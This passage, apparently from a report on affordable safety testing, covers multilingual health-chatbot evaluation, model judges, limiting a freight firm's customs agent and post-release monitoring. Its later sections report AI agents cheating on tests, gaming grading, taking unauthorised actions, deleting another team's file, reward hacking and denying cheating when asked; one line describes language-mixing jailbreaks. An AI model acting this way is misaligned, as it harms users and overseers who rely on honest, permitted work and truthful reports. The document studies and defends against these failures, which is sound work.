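| Machine translation | None | Almost nothing | Its own errors, slang and local harms |
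| Machine translation edited by speakers | 25 hours | $750 | Harms absent from the English original |
| Prompts written by speakers | 75 hours | $2,250 | Harms the writers did not think of |

Machine translation is a good way to start. Gaikwad translated the prompts, ran the model and graded the answers on one laptop in about two hours. Software can score translations for fluency and accuracy, but it can't determine whether a harmful request is still harmful. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), which translated seven English test sets into 11 languages, warns that a fluent translation may no longer test the same thing. *SEA-Guard* (2026) notes that SEALS, a Southeast Asian benchmark, was translated with Google Translate and had no human checks.

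Checking a small sample of translated prompts takes little work. For *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), native speakers rated 50 prompts per language for naturalness and faithfulness to the original. For *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) checked 100 machine translations into Indonesian and found that prompts from one source read badly and those from another lacked local relevance. A native speaker then edited the prompts, replacing US social security numbers with Indonesian identity numbers and pounds with kilograms. Units matter even more in a health test, because a child's dose often depends on weight.

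The best evidence on what translation misses comes from Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*. They hired 50 speakers of Southeast Asian languages at $18 an hour to edit machine translations and write new prompts, then used the prompts mainly to test safety filters, models that detect harmful text. On general prompts, the filters scored 5.7 points lower out of 100 in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. Prompts that native speakers wrote about local festivals, landmarks and public figures were no harder than the general ones. But on requests for content that broke local taboos, scores were about 36 points lower, even in English.

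Part of that drop is an artefact of the measure, which falls when harmful items are rarer. The taboo set contained more borderline prompts, which Tasawong and colleagues counted as safe. When they graded answers instead of prompts and counted borderline cases as harmful, the drop was 21 points. Local knowledge still mattered far more than language. A developer with little money should therefore spend it first on finding out what is dangerous locally, because adding local names to a prompt does not make it a better test.

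Natively written prompts can also produce a misleading score. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,717 prompts from native Kazakh speakers, who imitated teenagers' questions and sometimes mixed in Russian words. GPT-4o refused 28.2% of a sample of 1,001, which the paper treats as evidence of safety gaps. But many of the prompts are innocent, such as whether it is normal to feel dizzy when standing up, and a model should answer them. A test set needs to describe a good answer to each prompt.

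A model can help expand a small set of natively written prompts. Azmi and colleagues wrote 321 prompts about Indonesian sensitivities and used a model to produce variations, keeping 1,042 prompts in total after checking them by hand. They used QwQ-32B because the safety filters of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 blocked the work. Variations on the same idea are not independent tests, so the larger set provides less evidence than its size suggests.

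When they tested models on the finished set, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 9.2% of prompts in formal Indonesian, 11.0% in Javanese and 19.2% in Minangkabau, a language of West Sumatra. Sailor2, a model built for Southeast Asia, did worst overall. It gave unsafe answers to 40.2% of prompts even in formal Indonesian, so the health assistant's developer shouldn't assume that a regional model is safer than a general one.

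### When the judge is weak in the language

Cheap testing relies on a model to grade answers, and that model may be no better at the language than the one it grades. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used such judges. Eight had not checked the judge's grades against human judgments or known correct answers in any language, and some of the others had checked them only in English. Earlier work in the survey found that GPT-4 tends to grade more generously than people do, particularly in lower-resource languages.

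Raw agreement with a human grader can make a judge look better than it is. If 95% of answers are safe, a judge that calls everything safe agrees with the expert 95% of the time and is useless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's human check of GPT-4o's labels, it ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi.

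A second model judge may not catch the first one's errors. Garg and colleagues had native speakers check 320 of their judge's labels in each Indian language. Kappa was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four languages but only 0.56 in Telugu, where the reviewer rejected 68 labels. In all 68, the judge had labelled the answer a refusal, but the reviewer thought the model had complied. A second model judge agreed closely with the first in Telugu (0.88), so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem. Four prompts caused 46 of the rejections and only one person reviewed each language, so the problem may be narrower than the kappa suggests.

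More encouragingly, people who checked 1,280 labels for *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) agreed with the model judge more than 92% of the time on average across ten languages, although that figure isn't corrected for chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that model judges agreed fairly well with each other on whether an answer was a refusal, but poorly on cultural sensitivity. The health assistant's developer can let a judge count refusals but should have a clinician check doses.

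Another option is to translate answers into English before judging them. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, this hardly changed the average results, but the correlation between individual judgments was only about 0.8. Translation is risky for answers about doses, because the program may turn a garbled instruction into a sensible one.

To calibrate the judge, the developer needs people to grade some of the answers it passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose the judge flags 20 of 240 answers. Clinicians grade all 20, plus 40 chosen at random from the other 220, and find 12 harmful answers among the flagged ones and one among the 40. At that rate, the 220 would contain about 5.5 harmful answers, so the judge caught roughly 12 of 17.5, or 69%. But it could have missed as many as 25, in which case it caught only about a third. With a sample this small, the earlier correction for judge error would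 be very rough, so the judge is better used as a filter.

### A test plan for the health assistant

The following plan takes 134 hours. It assumes that speakers cost $30 an hour and clinicians $150, and that the clinicians read the language.

| Task | Speakers' hours | Clinicians' hours |
|---|---|---|
| List local harms: four speakers and two clinicians, four hours each | 16 | 8 |
| Edit 240 machine-translated prompts | 20 | 0 |
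| Write and check 120 native prompts | 30 | 0 |
| Rewrite 60 prompts in mixed language | 6 | 0 |
| Note what a safe answer to each native prompt must contain | 0 | 8 |
| Grade 240 answers by hand, 48 of them twice | 0 | 24 |
| Test the fallback to a nurse or another language | 4 | 2 |
| Retest after repairs | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 84 | 50 |

The total cost is $10,020, or about $2 per user. If no clinician reads the language, a speaker has to work alongside a clinician during grading, which adds at least 24 speaker hours, or $720. Finding the people may be harder than paying them. Tasawong and colleagues could not find annotators who met their requirements for Laos or Cambodia, whose main languages each have millions of speakers.

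Clinicians and speakers of the language can help list local harms. Clinicians know which mistakes send people to hospital, and speakers know what people call their medicines and which remedies they use at home. The list might include a traditional remedy that interacts with a blood thinner, a word that means both "stomach" and "womb", or a brand that sells the same syrup in two strengths. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) is a useful model, with 25 kinds of harm for each country, drawn from that country's institutions, online platforms and laws.

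**Dividing the budget.** Translated prompts suit dangers that are the same everywhere, such as overdoses and stroke symptoms. They also help locate faults. If the assistant answers correctly in English but not in the regional language, the fault lies in the language or in the search for the right document. If it fails in both, the document or the model is probably wrong. Native prompts cover the list of local harms. Each takes 19 minutes, including the clinician's note, against five for a translated prompt, so the plan includes half as many native prompts but spends nearly twice as much time on them. After 40 prompts of each kind, the developer should check which kind is finding new serious faults and shift hours to it.

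**Grading by hand.** Clinicians grade all 180 answers to native and mixed-language prompts, where the judge is least likely to be reliable, and 60 answers to translated prompts. The judge grades all 420 answers, so the developer can compare its labels with the clinicians' for each kind of prompt. A second clinician grades 48 answers to show how much clinicians disagree with each other, which limits how much agreement the developer can expect from the judge.

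**Mixing languages.** People who speak a regional language often use the national language for medicines, numbers and school subjects. In one experiment covered by Lemofouet and colleagues, deliberately mixing languages in a harmful request got past GPT-4's safety training in 40% of cases. Ordinary users may mix languages without any such aim, for example by writing a drug's name in another script or switching language halfway through a question. The 60 mixed prompts should include these habits. Graders should also check the language of the reply, since GPT-4o often answered Azmi and colleagues' Minangkabau prompts in Indonesian.

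The assistant needs a fallback that passes some questions to a person, including those about poisoning, pregnancy and children's doses. If no nurse is available, it can show an approved leaflet in the national language, but only after asking whether the user can read it. An emergency message should appear immediately, at any hour. Speakers of the regional language should test the fallback with as many wordings as they can, because a filter that catches "poisoned" may miss the local expression for it.

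Falling back to a nurse can cost more than the tests. If 4% of the 50,000 conversations a year go to a nurse for ten minutes each, that takes 333 hours and costs about $16,700 at $50 an hour, or $3.33 per user. The 420 test prompts are not a random sample of real questions, so they cannot justify narrowing the fallback for questions about doses to save money.

### Sharing one test set for a language

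Several developers working in the same language could share the list of harms, the prompts and the clinicians' notes. These take 88 of the 134 hours but cost only $4,560, because they are mostly speakers' hours. Each developer would still pay $5,460 to grade its own product's answers, test its fallback and retest after repairs. If four developers shared, each would pay $6,600 instead of $10,020, a saving of about a third. A language with 200,000 speakers may not have a second health assistant, but a school or government office with its own chatbot could reuse some of the prompts. Developers in neighbouring languages could reuse the English versions and much of the list of harms.

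The owner of the test set should not sell a competing product, and needs lasting access to speakers and clinicians. A university's language department working with a teaching hospital would fit, as would a health ministry or a speakers' association with medical advisers. But a university can lose interest when a grant ends, and a ministry may avoid prompts that embarrass it. The owner also needs yearly funding, perhaps from public funds, to update the set as medicines and slang change.

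Publishing the whole set would let everyone inspect it, but would soon spoil it as a test. Model developers may train on it by accident, and product developers can adjust their prompts until the known questions pass. Azmi and colleagues show how good results can look when the training prompts resemble the test prompts. After they fine-tuned Sailor2 on prompts from the same collection as their test set, its unsafe answers in Javanese fell from 196 to 45 out of 500. Some of that improvement is surely real, since the training was only in formal Indonesian, but users with different questions would probably see a smaller one.

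The owner could publish half of the prompts as examples and keep the rest private, giving developers only their scores and the kinds of fault found. Even private prompts become less reliable with use, because each test leaves them in the developer's logs. Replacing 30 native prompts a year would take about nine and a half hours, including the clinician's notes. The owner should send the private prompts through ordinary user accounts, a few at a time, so that neither the model nor its developer can easily distinguish them from real questions.

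## Testing and limiting an agent built for one customer

Developers working in the same language can at least share a list of harms, but the freight firm has nobody to share one with. Its customs agent works with one firm's systems, customers and paperwork, so no public benchmark fits it and no other buyer helps pay for testing. A test run of an agent also costs more than a test question for a chatbot. The firm can save some money by choosing its tests well, but far more by limiting what the agent can do.

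### Why an agent costs more to test

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task, and at every step the model rereads the record of everything so far. If each step adds k tokens to that record, a run of n steps makes the model read roughly

k × n(n + 1)/2

tokens. That is 55k for ten steps and 820k for forty, so four times as many steps means about fifteen times as much reading. Vendors often discount text that the model has read before, which softens the increase.

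The table shows what one pass through some public benchmarks cost in June 2026. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected the prices from leaderboards. The ranges cover Claude 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost of one pass | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 500 | $715–935 | $1.43–1.87 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (the same, with images) | 517 | $641–2,270 | $1.24–4.39 |
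| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 165 | $122–1,305 | $0.74–7.91 |
| Commit0 (writing software libraries) | 54 | $64–674 | $1.19–12.48 |

No model was the cheapest on every benchmark. Compared with Claude 5, GPT-5.5 cost about a tenth as much on GAIA, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about a tenth as much on Commit0. A firm should therefore price a few of its own tasks before choosing a model. If the freight firm accepts ten false declarations a year, it needs about 900 clean runs. These would cost between $670 and $11,200 at these rates, and the same again after each change to the model, the instructions or the tools.

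Agents also take different paths through the same task, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. An agent that handles a particular shipment correctly 90% of the time will get it right five times in a row only 59% of the time. Small chances of error also add up within a run. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the whole run has an 82% chance of being right.

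The test environment may be the largest extra cost. An agent can do harm directly by filing, paying or deleting something, whereas a wrong answer on a screen does harm only if someone acts on it. The developer therefore needs a copy of the firm's systems, and must reset it after every run and check what changed in it instead of trusting the agent's report. The copy must also have no connection to live systems. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation.

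### Using fewer test runs

Shi and colleagues tried to shorten each run. They trained a program on past runs of other agents, then used it to stop new runs once the outcome looked certain. On three benchmarks this cut 13% to 26% of the steps. The program correctly predicted the outcome of 89% to 97% of the runs it stopped, and agents' scores changed by only one or two percentage points on average. It identified failures more reliably than successes. On one set of command-line tasks, with a type of agent that was not in its training data, only 69% of the runs it classified as successful were.

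The freight firm can't easily copy this, because the program learned from more than 21,000 runs by dozens of agents on the same public tasks. Stopping early also prevents the firm from seeing what the agent would have done next. A customs agent that has entered the right value could still file the declaration twice.

Another way to reduce the cost of testing is to run only some of the tasks. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared fourteen ways of choosing tasks on ten public benchmarks. The best method for estimating success rates sorted tasks into categories by features such as type and length, then took one from each category in turn. Using it to choose 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified cut the cost of testing one agent from $225 to $47, and the estimated success rate was off by 0.8 percentage points. But random choice was competitive.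 Across agents, its median error on that benchmark was 3.3 points, compared with 1.8 for the category method. On a set of programming-contest problems, random choice did much better, with an error of 4.2 points compared with 13.8 for the category method.

An error of 0.8 percentage points hardly matters for the agents in this study, which typically failed between 27% and 77% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. But an estimate with that error would be useless to the freight firm. Its target of ten false declarations in 3,000 is a failure rate of 0.33%, and the error is more than twice that.

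Tests chosen to find failures, like questions that experts write to trip a system up, don't show how often failures happen. Asgari and colleagues had a language model rate the difficulty of tasks, then ran the 100 it judged hardest. The typical agent failed 53 of them, compared with 27.4 of 100 random ones. Those 53 failures are useful to a developer looking for faults to repair, but anyone who treats 53% as the overall failure rate will think the agent is about twice as bad as it is. Estimating the failure rate this way gave a median error of 25.8 percentage points.

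A developer can test difficult cases heavily and still get an honest rate, provided it picks at random within each group of cases and knows how common each group is. The overall rate is then

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where each w is a group's share of real use and each p is the failure rate in that group. Suppose a tenth of the firm's shipments are complicated, with several currencies or discounts. The agent gets 12 of 200 complicated test shipments wrong (6%) and 1 of 200 simple ones (0.5%). The raw rate is 13 in 400, or 3.25%, which would mean about 98 false declarations a year. The weighted rate is 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 0.5%, or 1.05%, which means about 32.

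Sometimes the firm only has to decide which of two agents is better. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) replayed completed benchmark results to see how early a tester could have stopped. A partial run counted as enough if it gave the wrong verdict at most 5% of the time, covered every group of tasks and left no more than a quarter of the comparisons undecided. AppWorld, which tests agents that operate everyday apps, needed only 15% of its tasks. The customer-service benchmark tau-bench needed 25%, and SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. For SWE-bench Lite, a smaller related benchmark, even 95% was not enough.

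The stopping point depends heavily on how small a difference the tester cares about. If one agent had to lead by more than ten points to count as better, running 35% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite was enough. The freight firm should therefore decide in advance how much better a new model must be to justify switching. It should not just run the cheapest tasks first. On tau-bench, running the cheapest quarter of the tasks used only 11.5% of the full cost, but it always included too few tasks from some groups and missed most of the large differences between agents, though that check covered only four agents. Huang's results also concern fixed sets of tasks, so they don't show how an agent will do on next month's shipments.

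### How to judge a run

Government testers from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere worked together in 2025 on how to test agents. Their main purpose was to improve the tests rather than to rank models, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). A group led by Singapore ran about 1,500 tasks in nine languages on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Another, led by the UK, used public cybersecurity tasks.

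UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* mainly recommends judging the steps an agent takes as well as the result. A customs agent that guesses an exchange rate and happens to be close produces an acceptable declaration, so a test that checks only the final value would pass it. But the agent will guess again on later declarations, and those guesses may be further off.

The two model judges that the testers tried disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient. The freight firm is looking for failures that occur in fewer than 1% of runs, so it can't rely on a judge that is wrong this often. It should use a program to compare fields such as value and tariff code, and have a clerk read the runs where the program finds a difference.

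An agent can also fail because the test is faulty. In the cybersecurity tasks, the two models encountered faults in the simulated computers in 13% to 40% of their failed tasks. Better agents might have worked around these faults, but the scores probably understate what the two models could do. To catch such faults, the firm can have a clerk complete each test shipment in the copy before the agent tries it. Agents can also pass tests undeservedly. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, searched the logs of its own agent tests and found cases where the agent had obtained the solution or gamed the grading. Someone should therefore read the logs from a sample of passed tests.

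Minor settings, such as how random a model's output is and how much text it can use, are worth a quick trial on a handful of tasks. One of the cybersecurity models got worse as testers made its output more random, and the other barely changed. Doubling the amount of text the agents could use, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens per attempt, produced almost no extra successes. These findings come from a few models that are no longer current, so a firm should repeat the trial rather than copy the settings.

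The agents passed far fewer safety tests than chatbots had. Even the best combinations of model and risk had pass rates of only about 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise on conversations. The gap is only a rough indication because the tasks and models differed, but it is a reason not to treat a model's good record in conversation as evidence about what it will do with tools.

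### Choosing the base model

The firm can get some evidence about agents for free. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The company that makes a model is a poor guide to how often it cheats, since two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

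Cheating here includes harmful shortcuts. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using. An AI agent processing customs declarations might similarly clear a backlog by deleting the ones it had trouble processing.

A buyer can rule out a model that scores 62.8% when another scores 0.8%, without further testing. But a difference between 0.8% and 1.1% is too small to help a buyer choose, because an agent that cheated one time in five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8%. The scores also don't measure whether a model can do the customer's work, such as reading an invoice.

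No model looks safe enough to trust without limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated on some. Most didn't admit it when asked, so an agent's own account of a run is weak evidence.

### Limits that replace tests

If the freight firm accepts only one false declaration a year, it needs 9,000 test runs without a false declaration, instead of 900. The firm takes three years to make 9,000 shipments, so it may not have enough records to test on, whatever each run costs.

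Now put a check between the agent and the customs authority. If the agent's failure rate is p and the check catches a share c of its failures, the rate of false declarations that get through is

p × (1 − c)

If the check catches 90% of errors (c = 90%), the agent may fail once in 300 declarations, and 900 runs without a failure are enough to show that it stays within that limit. The developer must also show that the check catches 90% of errors, by planting 29 errors and confirming that it catches them all. This takes about 930 tests in total, compared with 9,000 without the check.

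Planting errors to test a check only works if the check catches the agent's real errors as often as the planted ones. When a supplier's invoice contains a mistake, the agent may copy it, and a check that reads the same invoice will approve the result. The planted errors should therefore resemble the ones found in testing.

If software makes an action impossible, c is 1 and the test plan no longer has to include the claim about the model. It only has to test a claim about ordinary software, which takes few tests because such software usually does the same thing every time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) finds fewer established practices for testing and releasing agents than for other stages of their life cycle, which is another reason to depend on the model as little as possible.

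**Least privilege** means giving the agent only the access its task requires. An agent without access to the bank account can't pay the wrong duty, so nobody has to test how carefully it handles payments. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 public complaints about agents, suggests how many problems this could prevent. A language model classified 43% of the complaints as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and 7% as unauthorised access, with some in several categories. It rated 3.4% as severe. The complaints are unverified, and they don't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody counted the runs that went well. Least privilege fails when business software offers only coarse permissions, where a login that can correct one record can also delete thousands. Access also tends to grow, because staff add a permission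 to solve an urgent problem and forget to remove it.

**Caps on spending and volume.** A cap limits the damage from a run of serious errors, so the safety argument doesn't have to claim that such a run will never happen. If the agent can file at most 20 declarations a day and a clerk checks the list each evening, a sudden fault can spoil at most 20 declarations before the clerk has a chance to notice. The cap doesn't prevent single mistakes or a small error repeated in every declaration. Staff may also raise it for a busy season and not lower it afterwards.

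**Reversible actions.** When the agent holds a draft for an hour before filing it, the firm has to show that somebody will notice an error within the hour and can undo it, rather than that the agent is right the first time. This safeguard fails if nobody checks the draft, or if the action has consequences the software can't reverse, such as an email that a customer has already read. Firms should practise the undo procedure, since many discover that a backup is incomplete only when they need it.

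**Deterministic checks.** A program can recalculate the declared value from the invoice lines, the freight charge and the day's exchange rate, so the firm can stop testing the agent's arithmetic. But the program can confirm only that the figures agree, not that the invoice is honest or complete. Agents may also try to pass the check and neglect the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which 33% of agents cheated in the first round after learning that work which passed the visible tests would be accepted. The check should therefore take its figures from records that the agent can't edit.

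**Human approval.** If a clerk carefully checks every declaration before approving it, the firm has much less to prove about the agent. At ten minutes each, this takes 500 hours a year and costs $25,000. But approval becomes routine. If the agent makes one error in 300 declarations, a clerk who approves twelve a day will see an error about once every five weeks. After a few months of correct declarations, the clerk may spend ten seconds on each instead of ten minutes, and a more accurate agent makes this worse. The firm can measure how often clerks catch errors by occasionally planting a false declaration, which the software holds back from filing. If clerks catch 14 of 20, then c is about 70%. Sending clerks fewer cases, and having them work out the value before they see the agent's, should help more than reminding them to be careful.

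**Staged release.** An agent that handles only simple, cheap shipments needs evidence only for those shipments. Casper and Mindermann describe a scheme from Amazon's cloud business called "progressive autonomy deployment", in which agents begin under mandatory human oversight and automatically lose autonomy after a security incident. Staged release fails when the early cases are easier than the later ones, because success is then weak evidence that the agent can handle the next stage. It also fails when a manager moves the agent to the next stage because three months have passed, without looking at the results.

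### The customs agent step by step

The developer starts by listing the harmful things the agent could do, and then blocks as many of them as possible.

| Harmful action | Limit | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the wrong duty | The agent has no access to the bank account | Permission settings |
| Deletes old records | It can read the archive but not change it | Permission settings |
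| Files a shipment twice | The filing program rejects repeated reference numbers | The filing program |
| Sends papers to the wrong customer | The agent writes drafts and a clerk sends them | Whether clerks notice a wrong address |
| Misses a deadline | An alarm alerts a clerk four hours before | The alarm |
| Files the wrong tariff code | Products new to the firm go to a clerk | The agent's choice of code for familiar products |
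| Files a false value | A program recalculates the value from the invoice | Whether the agent misreads invoices or leaves out costs |

Only tariff codes and values still need large numbers of agent runs. The firm can use last year's 3,000 declarations as test cases, because they record the codes and values that staff filed. Some of those will be wrong, so a clerk should check every disagreement before counting it as the agent's error.

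The developer first tests the agent on difficult shipments from the archive, using the copy of the firm's systems, to find and fix faults. The developer then stops changing the agent and tests it on 150 low-value shipments, chosen at random from those not yet used.

Next, the agent works beside the staff for three months. It drafts a declaration for each of about 750 shipments but files none of them, while clerks prepare and file their own as usual. A program compares the two versions. If they differ in 5% of cases and a clerk needs ten minutes to settle each one, the work takes about six hours in total. Clerks should not see the agent's draft before finishing their own, or the comparison will show little. Matching declarations can still be wrong, because a misleading invoice can lead the agent and the clerk to make the same mistake.

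Release then goes by the value of the shipment. The bands below are invented, and the firm still accepts ten false declarations a year.

| Shipment value | Declarations a year | Who files |
|---|---|---|
| Under $2,000 | 1,800 | The agent, and a clerk checks one in 20 |
| $2,000–50,000 | 1,050 | The agent, after a clerk approves |
| Over $50,000 | 150 | A clerk, using the agent's draft |

About 450 of the 750 shipments in the trial fall in the lowest band. With the 150 from the archive, that makes 600. If the agent handles them all without a false declaration, its failure rate in that band is probably below 0.5%, or fewer than nine false declarations a year.

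The middle band would need much more evidence. The firm would need about 3,150 clean cases, or three years of approvals without an error, before letting the agent file these declarations alone with at most one false declaration a year. It could instead accept three false declarations a year in this band and wait one year, or keep paying $8,750 a year for approval. The clean cases count as evidence only if the clerks are checking, so the firm should keep planting errors throughout. For shipments over $50,000, ten minutes of a clerk's time on each costs $1,250 a year in total, less than almost any serious attempt to prove that the agent can do without the check.

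The firm should sort shipments by the value on the customer's order, not the value the agent calculates. Otherwise, a $60,000 shipment that the agent misreads as $600 would fall into the band that needs no approval. Weapons parts, medicines and other controlled goods should go to a clerk whatever they cost, because the penalty has little to do with the price.

Listing the harms, setting permissions and writing the checks might take 36 hours, and building the copy another 40, all at $150 an hour. With 900 runs at $2 each and the clerks' six hours, the plan would cost about $13,500, not counting the runs on difficult shipments. That is $4.50 per declaration in the first year, compared with $20 for the $60,000 round of testing assumed at the start.

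## Monitoring a system that few people use

The customs agent's release plan works only if somebody notices when the agent gets worse. A company with millions of users can release a product early, see what goes wrong and fix it within days, but a firm that files 250 declarations a month may wait most of a year to learn as much.

### How long a rise in failures stays hidden

Suppose the agent files one false declaration in 1,000, or about one every four months. If a change in the underlying model triples the rate to 3 in 1,000, the agent will file one about every six weeks. Even then, 47% of months will have no false declarations, so a clean month is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

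A Poisson test shows how long the firm must wait for good evidence. If a system fails at rate p, the expected number of failures in n uses is μ = np, and the probability of exactly k failures is

μᵏe^(−μ)/k!

The firm chooses how many failures will trigger an alarm. It wants at most a 5% chance of an alarm if the failure rate is still 1 in 1,000, and at least an 80% chance (the test's power) if the rate has tripled. The table shows these chances for 3,000 declarations.

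| Alarm at | False alarm, if the rate is still 1 in 1,000 | Correct alarm, if the rate is 3 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 failures | 8.4% | 88% |
| 7 failures | 3.4% | 79% |
| 8 failures | 1.2% | 68% |

Seven false declarations is the lowest alarm threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm under 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the tripled failure rate, the firm needs 3,025 declarations, which takes just over a year. A test after six months, with the same limit on false alarms, would detect the tripled rate only 47% of the time. The firm can raise the alarm as soon as the agent files its seventh false declaration, but at the tripled rate that takes about nine months on average.

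The refrigeration adviser answers 1,000 questions a month, so the same test takes three months. It takes about three weeks for the health assistant and about four minutes for a product with a million uses a day. These times assume that somebody recognises every failure. If the freight firm notices only 70% of its false declarations, it needs 17 months instead of 12. Customs authorities may find some false declarations only in an audit years later.

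The firm can detect large changes much sooner. If the failure rate rises tenfold, to 1 in 100, the firm can detect the change from two failures in 300 declarations, which takes about five weeks. Counting failures can reveal a breakdown in a small-market system, but not a gradual decline. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on monitoring that can't distinguish a failing system from a working one, requires monitoring for some uses of AI to detect failures at the 1-in-1,000 level. The freight firm could adopt this requirement, but couldn't meet it for most of the first year.

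### What to do each month instead

The firm needs to track signs of trouble that are more common than false declarations. The times below are assumptions, and clerks cost $50 an hour, as before.

| Task | Hours a month | What it is good at finding |
|---|---|---|
| Check 20 random declarations by hand | 3.3 | Faults that affect many declarations |
| Record near misses and staff overrides | 1 | A rise in errors before they do harm |
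| Look at unusual inputs | 1 | Shipments the tests did not cover |
| Rerun 30 old shipments, three times each | 1, plus $180 in model fees | A changed model, tool or document |
| Check the suspension triggers and suppliers' notices | 0.5 | Changes that need a decision |
| Total | 6.8 | |

This comes to about $520 a month, or $2.09 per declaration. The firm pays roughly $6,300 every year, nearly half the cost of the $13,500 test plan. Few small developers seem to budget for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

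**The hand-checked sample.** The release plan already requires a clerk to check one in 20 of the declarations that the agent files alone, which is seven or eight a month. Checking 20 a month would give an 88% chance each month of catching a fault that affects a tenth of those declarations, but only an 18% chance of catching one that affects 1%. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) warns that average scores mostly reflect frequent, easy cases and hide rare, severe failures, so the firm might take half the sample from complicated shipments. As in testing, the clerk should also read the record of the agent's steps for a few of the sampled declarations. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) also recommends automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool use and repeated failed steps.

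One advantage of low volume is that an expert can read everything that matters, which no mass-market developer could do. The adviser gets about 50 questions a month on opening pipework. An engineer who spends two minutes on each answer can grade them all in under two hours, for $250 a month, or $50 per dairy per year.

**Near misses and overrides.** A near miss is an error that a person or an automated check catches before it does harm. If the checks catch 90% of the agent's errors, there are nine near misses for every false declaration that gets through. Counting all errors instead of only those that get through raises the normal rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, so the firm can detect a tripling of the error rate in about 300 declarations, or five weeks instead of a year. No other method on the list gains as much for an hour's work. It depends on the checks catching a constant share of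 errors, because near misses also rise when a clerk becomes more careful.

When a clerk overrides the agent by changing its draft, recording the override and the reason takes perhaps three minutes. The firm shouldn't leave this to software alone. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

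**Unusual inputs.** Every declaration provides evidence about inputs, even when the agent handles it correctly. Suppose 2% of the test shipments came from new suppliers, but 10% of this month's 250 do. That is 25 shipments instead of the expected five, a difference that is obvious without a statistical test. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes more elaborate checks on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents text. For 250 declarations, a program that flags new suppliers, products, currencies and invoice languages is probably enough. A flagged shipment may be ordinary, but the firm's test results are weaker evidence of how the agent will handle it.

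**The fixed test set.** The 30 old shipments should have right answers that are already known, and the set should stay the same from month to month, so that any new failure points to a change in the system. Because agents vary between runs, each shipment needs several runs. Testers used to reduce this variation by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed this setting from the October 2026 version of its interface, and Google deprecated its own in July. If a fault spoils a tenth of shipments, a set of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one that is affected.

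**Written triggers.** The firm should decide before launch what will make it suspend the agent, because a manager with a backlog of shipments will find reasons to wait. Its triggers might be:

- two false declarations in one month
- one false declaration for controlled goods
- any action outside the agent's permissions
- an old shipment that passed all three runs last month and fails all three now
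- a change of model that nobody has tested.

At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the first trigger would go off by chance about once in three years. At the tripled rate, it would go off after about six months on average, sooner than the seventh failure. It gives more false alarms than the Poisson test, with about a 28% chance of at least one in a year. That may be acceptable, since a week's suspension costs about $960 if clerks need 20 minutes to prepare a declaration themselves. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* argues that the choice of test should depend on the consequences of false alarms and of late detection. The health assistant's developer should be slower to suspend the whole service, since its users may have nowhere else to go, and might switch off only answers about doses.

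### When the model changes or disappears

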